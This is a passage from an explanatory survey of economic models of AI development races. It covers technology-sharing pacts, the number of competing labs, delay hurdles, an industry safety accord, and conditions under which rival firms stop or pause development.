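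In their model, each of two states decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Each new discovery has some chance of being transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, they go back to acting without a deal, which usually means racing. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. There are also fewer failures because only one state experiments.

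Whether the pact holds depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to give anything away. In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard breaks the pact, and if it is three or more, the leader does.

The value of ordinary discoveries matters too:

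| Value of each ordinary discovery | Can the states avoid a race? |
|---|---|
| Low | Yes, if the gap is large enough |
| Intermediate | Only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, and the stakes of being first are high |
| Very high | No |

When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard may drop out without a deal, or the leader may share to prevent the laggard's failures. When they are worth more, the laggard will do research no matter how far behind it is, and the leader shares only out of fear of being overtaken. In the example, the loss per period from losing the race is four times the cost of research. If the loss only equals that cost, the pact fails whatever the size of the lead, because the leader has too little to fear.

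A wider prize spread therefore makes this pact easier to sustain, whereas in the earlier models it made teams more careless. These effects are compatible because a wider spread makes an actual race more dangerous, which gives a leader with a close rival more reason to make concessions to avoid one. But an agreement to share the final prize could weaken the leader's reason to keep sharing discoveries along the way.

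Sharing technology can prevent a race where cash payments fail. If the leader pays the laggard to stop research, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before that point, so the deal can collapse at the outset. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

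Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. They test each problem separately. The laggard is least tempted to do secret research when the breakthrough is probably far off or when failures are common or severe.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for the idea that sharing technology discourages countries from building weapons. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The countries without weapons insisted on access to civilian technology, and the United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees of access before the treaty was approved in 1968. But some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these also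 finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances and promises of protection probably discouraged some countries too, so the number of nuclear states doesn't measure the effect of sharing technology.

An AI pact would also require a harder concession than the nuclear treaty did, because the laggard would have to let its rival be first to a technology that neither has yet. Five countries already had nuclear weapons when that treaty was signed. The leader in AI would have to find discoveries it could share that would satisfy the laggard without bringing it too close to the breakthrough. That may be difficult if ordinary and transformative AI come from the same research.

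## How the number of companies changes the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, and in patent race models that don't include a disaster, it makes the invention arrive sooner. In both cases, the new teams bring their own skill or money. But a government that breaks up or merges AI companies mostly changes who controls existing researchers and chips.

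*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

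### Dividing the same resources among more firms

An example simpler than their model shows why. Suppose an industry uses 30 units of computing power for speed and 30 for safety, and a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the computing power used for speed. If there are two firms, each uses 15 units for speed, and moving one unit from safety to speed raises a firm's chance from 50% to 51.6%. If there are ten firms, each uses 3 units for speed, and the same move raises a firm's chance from 10% to 12.9%.

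Cutting safety spending by one unit also makes the firm's system more dangerous. One unit is a sixth of a small firm's resources but only a thirtieth of a large firm's. If danger depends on the proportion of its resources that the winner spent on safety, the cut adds five times as much danger for the small firm. But the small firm wins only a fifth as often, so both firms expect the same loss from the cut. The small firm gains more for that loss, so it cuts further.

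To see where the cutting stops, suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 100. A firm that spent everything on safety would have a 70% chance of building a safe system, and one that spent half on safety would have a 35% chance. In equilibrium:

| Firms | Part of the pool spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Average value of finishing first |
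|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 44% | 12 |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | 52% | −3 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "critical market size" for the number of firms at which finishing first stops being worthwhile. In this example it is five. With ten firms, a firm loses an average of 3 if it finishes first and 52 if a rival does. It still races because it expects to lose 47 by racing and 52 by giving up.

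In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains this behaviour in similar terms. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Rivals in Tan's model deploy at an expected loss for the same reason, but whether they do so depends on the value and safety of the technology. In the three economists' model, crowding alone can push firms to do this.

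The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. A cap on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

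### The price of a month's delay

Gan measures how much safer a month's delay would have to make the race for a lab to accept the delay. In this model, each lab has its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the industry's total instead of taking a share of a fixed pool.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain.

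If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and the winner also receives a prize Π. The hurdle for accepting a delay depends on five quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its payoff that a lab loses by receiving it a month later.
- κ is the decisiveness of the contest. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e to the power κ.
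- π is the prize as a proportion of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB).
- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if every lab takes one month longer.

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later than its equally fast rivals. It accounts for one Nth of the industry's danger, so its delay lowers total hazard by V/N. Waiting costs it r. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by the prize and dividing by the lab's average payoff, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay only if

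V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all labs slow down together. The hazard falls by the full V, no lab's odds of winning change, and each lab loses only r. Each lab should therefore accept the rule if V ≥ r.

Gan's main example has three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. A month's delay reduces a lab's payoff by 0.25% through waiting and 2.5% through worse odds, or 2.75% in total. A lab that delays alone brings only a third of the benefit of a delay by all three, so V has to be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for the delay to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, V only has to be at least 0.25%.

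### Results for different numbers of labs

The example starts from two assumptions that largely determine its results. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that three racing labs would each put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The value of κ is the one that makes them choose that speed. The 75% for three labs is therefore an input, and the model's contribution is to show how the risk would change under other conditions:

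| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
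| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The hurdle is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Four labs would put even more of their computing power into capability than the table shows, but they are limited to 95% because safety research takes up the other 5%.

The very low research shares near the bottom of the table also depend on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Over 69 months it grows almost 3,000-fold, so even 0.06% of it eventually supports a great deal of research. If companies bought fewer chips because they had less use for them, progress would be even slower under the same rule.

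Gan's prize is already partly shared. The main example sets Π at three times B, so the winner ends up with 4B and each of the two losers with B. Gan also tries other values of π while keeping κ fixed. Converting them into shares of the total gives:

| Winner's part | Each loser's part | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 8% | 81% |
| 67% | 17% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 49% |
| 33% | 33% | 12% |

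Reducing the winner's share from two thirds to one half lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. This reduction in share has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive, because the hurdle depends only on the product of κ and π. Even with an equal split, the risk is twice as high as under a common rule, because each lab still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

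### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Three labs race faster than a common rule would allow for two reasons. Speed improves their odds of winning the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds (the hazard externality). Removing one or both of these gives four cases, shown here with the hurdle for a month's delay and the chance of catastrophe:

| | Lab counts a third of the danger it adds | Lab counts all the danger it adds |
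|---|---|---|
| **Speed helps win the prize** | 8.3%; 75% risk | 2.75%; 33% risk |
| **Speed does not help** | 0.75%; 12% risk | 0.25%; 6% risk |

Removing the contest and having the labs count all the danger they add together lower the risk from 75% to 6%, a gap of 69 percentage points. How much of that gap the contest seems to explain depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. If the labs first start counting all the danger they add, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the gap.

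Neither figure is more correct than the other, because each cause makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a benefit three times as large before it will wait. The loss from waiting is 0.25% without a contest and 2.75% with one, so tripling it adds much more when there is a contest. Gan also reports the average of the two figures, 65%.

The answer changes if the assumed danger is lower. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25% and refits the model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, and 44% on average. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose 50%, because impatience and the neglect of others' losses alone make them go faster.

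Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume such a fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that many experts would start from a much lower number. At 25%, a common rule is still safer than a race, but the race no longer causes most of the danger.

### Publishing everything

Some forms of openness could slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab immediately publishes each discovery about capability, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together. With N labs, one lab's research changes both the shared danger and the arrival date by 1/N as much as the whole industry's research does, so each lab faces the same trade-off between them as someone setting a common rule. In the three-lab example, the average research share falls to 0.06%.

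Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion about openness, because shared algorithms can leave more developers close to the front, with less time for safety. The two arguments differ on what remains private. Gan's ideal case leaves nothing to race for, while in Bostrom's, developers can still gain an advantage from the last steps or from having more chips. In practice, publication is closer to Bostrom's case, since it usually comes late and leaves some research secret. Published discoveries also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

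### Restraint by one lab

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals reduce their own research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the rivals didn't respond, the risk would be about 61%, so most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own caution. The total reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Gan stresses how far this falls short, but it is a substantial effect for one lab of three acting without the others' agreement.

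When one lab slows down slightly in a race between equals, the others slow down if Π/B is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, the value in Gan's example, and with four it is 8. So the more labs there are, the more likely a small slowdown is to make rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They told UChicago Harris that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach.

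If all the labs promised to slow down, each would gain by breaking the promise as long as the others kept it. At the pace set by the common rule, a month's delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing lab requires to justify waiting.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

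- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

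Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each lab with as much to gain from going faster. It could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. They would also speed up if audits made safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would lower the risk to 63% if the labs' speed stayed the same, but only to 66% once they speed up.

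The fall to 54% is larger than a single lab could achieve by slowing almost to a halt. However, the accord doesn't specify how much any company must spend on safety. Gan's model also doesn't represent an auditor who finds a dangerous fault and persuades the board to delay a release, so it can't show whether the four layers would work as intended.

### When more rivals need not mean more haste

The rise in risk from 53% to 75% to 81% depends partly on how Gan counts danger. In those results, three labs working at a given pace are together no more dangerous than two, so each new lab reduces the part of the total danger that every other lab is responsible for. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, the hurdles change:

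| Labs | Hurdle if total danger at a given pace is fixed | Hurdle if each lab's danger is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the last column, adding a fourth or fifth lab makes each lab slightly less eager to race, because each is less likely to win and a month's lead adds less to its chance. Total danger still rises in Gan's calculations as the number of labs goes from one to five, because each added lab could itself cause a catastrophe, even if it makes the others more careful. The case for fewer labs therefore still holds in this version, but for a different reason.

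Rivals can also give a company a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and perhaps deploy it later. If one firm deploys, everyone learns whether its system is safe. The two systems are probably similar, so the firm that waited learns something about its own without taking the risk.

Two examples built on their assumptions show how this can work against the usual pressure to be first. Both firms' systems are safe or both are unsafe, with a 40% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods if one firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs a lone deployer 200 and then leaves the market. Firms that deploy together share the gains and losses equally. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later. The examples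 differ in how much it keeps and how well tests detect danger. The figures are one firm's average payoffs:

| | First firm keeps 55%, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems | First firm keeps 90%, tests catch them all |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 20 | 20 |
| It deploys now, rival waits | 13 | 34 |
| It waits, rival deploys now | 27 | 6 |
| Both wait and test | 16 | 30 |

In the left-hand example, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both end up with 16, although they could have had 20 by deploying together. In the right-hand example, each does better by deploying now, so both get 20 when they could have had 30 by waiting. A large advantage for the first firm to deploy makes both rush, as in the winner-take-all models, but if the advantage is small, each waits in the hope that the other will take the risk.

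Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the rush occurs when the chance of danger is fairly low. When the chance is higher, the firms wait for each other, and when it is higher still, neither would deploy early even if they cooperated. The rush is also more likely when the firms' systems are more alike, because both are then more likely to be safe, so a firm that went first would have a rival to gain an advantage over.

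The incentive to wait depends on the accident being survivable. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, and its rival learns from the failure and carries on. If the first failure destroyed everyone's payoff, as in Gan's model, the firm that waited could not use what it learned. The result therefore applies better to faulty products than to a loss of control over a very powerful system.

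Competition can also encourage safety work against ordinary faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because a product's safety is hard to separate from its quality, but that companies are neglecting the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes. A merger could therefore make companies less careful about faults that customers notice but more careful about a shared disaster.

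### Would fewer companies be safer?

In Gan's formula, a single lab faces the same hurdle, r, as labs under a common rule, because it has no rival to beat and bears all the losses its danger would cause within the industry. Cutting the number of labs from three to two achieves much less, lowering the risk from 75% to 53%. A common rule that delays three labs by at most a year lowers it slightly further, to 47%, without closing a company. Mergers may be easier to enforce than a rule on research, because an authority can count companies more easily than it can see how they use their chips.

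Merging companies also has drawbacks that neither Gan nor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure. Choi and colleagues cite the risk of "single points of failure", where one fault disrupts banks, hospitals and other services that all depend on the same few AI systems. A company without rivals would also have more power over its customers and perhaps over the government that is supposed to regulate it. *The Polarity Problem* makes a related argument about the AI systems themselves, that a world with several power-seeking AGIs tends to be safer than a world with one.

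A public project might reduce the danger without giving one private company the whole market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. Not every new entrant would then make a race worse, but the public project would have to stay cautious when it fell behind.

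Coordination between separate companies avoids some of the drawbacks of a merger, but it can conflict with competition law. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may already raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow research would raise stronger concerns, because customers would wait longer for better products. Gan suggests that the law could treat rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

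Even a company with no rivals would not necessarily deploy AI at the best time for society. In Choi and colleagues' model, a monopolist ignores both the benefits that go to consumers and any harm for which it is not liable. Its timing is best for society only if these two balance. If a safe system is worth as much to consumers as to the company, the company should be liable for half the harm from an unsafe one. If it is liable for less, it deploys too readily.

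## Models in which rivals watch each other and can stop

In most of the models so far, each team chooses only once, so a team that holds back lets its rival get ahead. In practice, companies and governments watch each other for years, and one that stops may lead its rival to stop too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this possibility in two papers, *Racing to Ruin*, in which a firm that stops can never restart, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can pause and resume.

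### When would a lone firm stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that improve their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival moves ahead. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and its hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. The hazard rate drops to zero once both firms have stopped, because the danger comes from developing new systems, not from using existing ones.

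Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to go on. If another month of progress would raise all its future profits by 3%, it continues when that month carries a 2% risk of disaster and stops when the risk is 4%.

This comparison sets an upper limit on how far the technology can go in any equilibrium, which is the point at which a firm would stop if its equally advanced rival had just stopped for good. If both firms reach that point, both stop, because each knows the other will see it stop and then have no reason to continue alone. Before that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would carry on for a while to gain a lead. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

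### A contest for market share

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the ceiling with a contest in which a firm with technology x₁, facing a rival with technology x₂, gets a share

e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

of a prize. The parameter γ measures how strongly shares respond to a lead. At γ = 0, each firm gets half whatever happens. A firm that is one unit ahead gets 73% at γ = 1 and 88% at γ = 2. The prize also grows with the firm's own technology, at a rate β. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ as the technology advances.

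When the firms are level, a little more technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of β + γ/2. The first part comes from the larger prize and the second from a larger share of it. The ceiling is where the hazard rate reaches the same level:

(1/κ) × log((β + γ/2)/λ₀),

or zero if this is negative. With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the results are:

| γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster on the way to the ceiling |
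|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the two firms could sign a binding agreement to stop together, they would stop at about 1.0 in all three cases. When both advance, the prize grows but each firm's share stays at one half, so γ doesn't affect their joint gain. Any advance beyond 1.0 comes from the contest for shares. As in the Tullock contest, firms can still race hard for a shared prize if their shares depend on performance.

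The firms don't always reach the ceiling. In an equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute, where one firm is expected to stop first, both firms stop together at the ceiling if γ is below about 1.8. Above that, one firm stops early, and the other continues for a while but also stops short of the ceiling. In an August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium ends at the ceiling if stopping there gives a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier point.

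A more dangerous technology makes the firms stop sooner. At γ = 1, doubling the starting hazard to 0.4 lowers the ceiling from 3.5 to 1.7 and the overall chance of disaster at the ceiling from 78% to 63%. In Tan's model, by contrast, the loss from a disaster cancels out, because each rival expects the other to deploy anyway.

This result depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays at the level it has reached when development stops. Stopping then spares a firm only further increases in the hazard. The firm therefore compares the growth rate of its profits with a ratio, the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the example, that ratio can never exceed 0.4. At γ = 1, profits grow at a rate of 0.8, so there is no ceiling. In this version, a hazard that is higher throughout prolongs the race,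 because firms already facing severe danger have little future left to protect. An AI system that remains dangerous for as long as it runs would fit this version better than the original.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The firms stop at the ceiling because each sees immediately what the other does. To find out what happens when news is slow, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm learn of the other's stop after a random delay. In their example, the firms would do best to stop at once. Taking the unit of time as a year, racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and a race leads to disaster after a year on average. Measured in years of current profit, a firm can expect:

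- 10 if both stop now;
- 1.2 if both race until the disaster;
- 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does.

With an average delay of one year, stopping first is worth 4.7, much more than racing is. It remains better until the average delay reaches 15 years. With a longer delay, stopping and racing forever are both equilibria. The limit is this long because a joint stop is worth much more than a race, and because the news may arrive early even when the average delay is long. If the hazard rate were 55% a year instead of 100%, the limit would be six years.

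Even with a short delay, firms may not stop straight away. If its rival has just stopped, a firm that keeps going until it learns this can expect 6.9, compared with 4.7 from stopping first. Each firm would therefore like the other to stop first, a situation economists call a war of attrition. Waiting hurts a firm while both are racing, and the advantage of stopping second shrinks as the delay gets shorter. Fudenberg and Koh find that, if the delay is short enough, firms overshoot the ceiling on average by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

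### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", and the same mathematics would cover one that doesn't believe in the danger. Two rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on a date they expect each other to keep, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. With the numbers above, the outcome depends as follows on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

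| Average delay | Every equilibrium is an endless race below | Some chance of stopping is guaranteed above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |

Between the two thresholds, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep, because each firm can carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and it loses little by doing so when the news arrives quickly. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes two years to arrive, both firms may stop. If it takes one year, they will certainly race forever, but if it takes six months, stopping is possible again.

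The thresholds are low because racing is so ruinous in this example. With a hazard rate of 55% a year and a one-year delay, every equilibrium is an endless race unless each firm thinks its rival is at least 30% likely to be rational. Above the upper threshold, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as their trust in each other rises. In the original example with a one-year delay, that chance is at most 25% if each firm is 20% likely to be rational, and at most 1.5% if each is 50% likely. But trust doesn't stop a firm that is determined to race. If each firm is 10% likely to be this type, there is a 19% chance that at least one will continue until the disaster.

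### Pausing while safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can choose any speed from a standstill to full speed and change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of a firm's full speed. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one stays within what current safety methods can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms face a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

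A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*. In an example from the paper, rescaled to years, *a* is 20% per year, *b* is 10%, the discount rate is 30% and safety advances at half speed.

Each year of racing brings half a year more progress than a year of pacing. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), or 5 percentage points a year. If the hazard rate is below 5% a year, this gain outweighs the danger, so both firms prefer to race and pacing can't last.

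If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, it loses (1 − g)a, or 10 points a year, by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If the hazard rate is above 10%, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even against such a rival, so the race is no longer an equilibrium.

This gives three regions:

| Hazard rate | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
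| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises as firms move further beyond the safe limit, the relevant figure is the constant hazard rate that would make a race equally bad for them. The table assumes that firms respond only to their current positions. Firms could also threaten to race forever if either breaks the pace. This threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary.

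The middle region is a coordination game. Suppose the hazard rate is 9%, the leader is at the safe limit and its rival is one year's progress behind. The leader can slow to the safe pace for two years while its rival catches up. If the rival then joins it at that pace, the leader can expect 3.70 times its current yearly profit. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, it can expect 3.40 times. If the leader races from the start, it can expect 3.45 times. The leader therefore does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to join in.

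A mutual pause works only if safety isn't too far behind. With a constant hazard rate of 9%, two firms that are level in the race would wait up to about 15 months for safety to catch up. If safety would take longer than that, they would rather race, because waiting would mean a long period of danger with no growth. A pause that both firms would accept today may no longer suit them after another year or two of racing.

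### What moves the boundaries

Changing the example shows how profits and safety progress affect the three regions:

| Change | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| Safety advances at 75% of full speed | 2.5% | 5% |
| Own progress pays more (a = 25%) | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Rival's progress hurts more (b = 15%) | 2.5% | 10% |
| Both rise by 10 points (a = 30%, b = 20%) | 5% | 15% |

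The last row represents a more winner-take-all market, where progress brings a firm more profit at its rival's expense. The lower boundary doesn't move, because these gains and losses cancel when both firms race. But the upper boundary rises, so a race can persist at hazard rates that were previously too high to sustain one. Sharing the prize more evenly would lower the upper boundary, making racing harder to sustain at high hazard rates, but it wouldn't make pacing possible where the firms jointly prefer to race.

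Faster progress in safety makes racing less dangerous, but also less profitable compared with pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that the net effect favours pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance beyond the safe limit, a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms care more about later dangers.

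The boundaries reflect the firms' profits and leave out harm to the public. At a hazard rate of 4% a year, both firms would willingly race despite a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Cooperation isn't always safe either. In part of the middle region, sufficiently patient firms can both do better by taking turns developing beyond the safe limit than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

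AI companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the pace can then race unseen for the whole lag and build a lead that its rival can't undo. With the original numbers and a constant hazard rate, the longest lag at which pacing can last is:

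| Hazard rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Openness about internal models therefore matters most when the danger only just outweighs the gains from racing. The paper suggests that firms could commit to openness by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. Its example is METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models.

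### A pause that gets harder to keep

The firms in both of these papers observe each other for free. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and includes the cost of inspection. Both countries continue their safety research during the pause. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes.

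Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a later breach would succeed faster. A breach that started two years into the pause would take the follower only 5.7 months. The leader would have to discover it and respond within that time, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

Inspection can deter cheating without catching every breach. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it cheats and the other country finds out in time and restarts. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so a country gains nothing by it. As the time available shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% requires more inspection. After about 19 months, the inspection needed costs more than either country gains from the pause. If inspection cost half as much, the pause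 could last almost 32 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts.

A pause between closely matched countries is more fragile. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. At the original cost of inspection, the pause would never begin.

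Extreme danger can also undermine a pause, because cheating is deterred only if the other country is willing to restart in response. In a scenario where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused even if the follower cheated, because restarting would cost money and add danger for a prize that would probably not survive. The follower could then cheat without fear of a response. In that scenario, the pause is self-sustaining only from about month 6, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to about month 10. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a higher hazard always favours pacing.

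### More rivals, safety work and disputed danger

All these models have only two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling extends to more firms if each sees immediately when another stops. In the contest for shares, γ/2 becomes γ(n − 1)/n for n firms. At γ = 1, the ceiling rises from 3.5 with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.5 with ten, because a firm with a smaller share has proportionally more to gain from a lead.

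In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. A second competitor creates the danger, but additional ones make the players less reckless. They all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. The number of companies therefore isn't enough to predict how far they will go. Neither Polborn's result nor the many-firm ceiling accounts for slow detection, which would probably be a greater problem with more rivals to watch.

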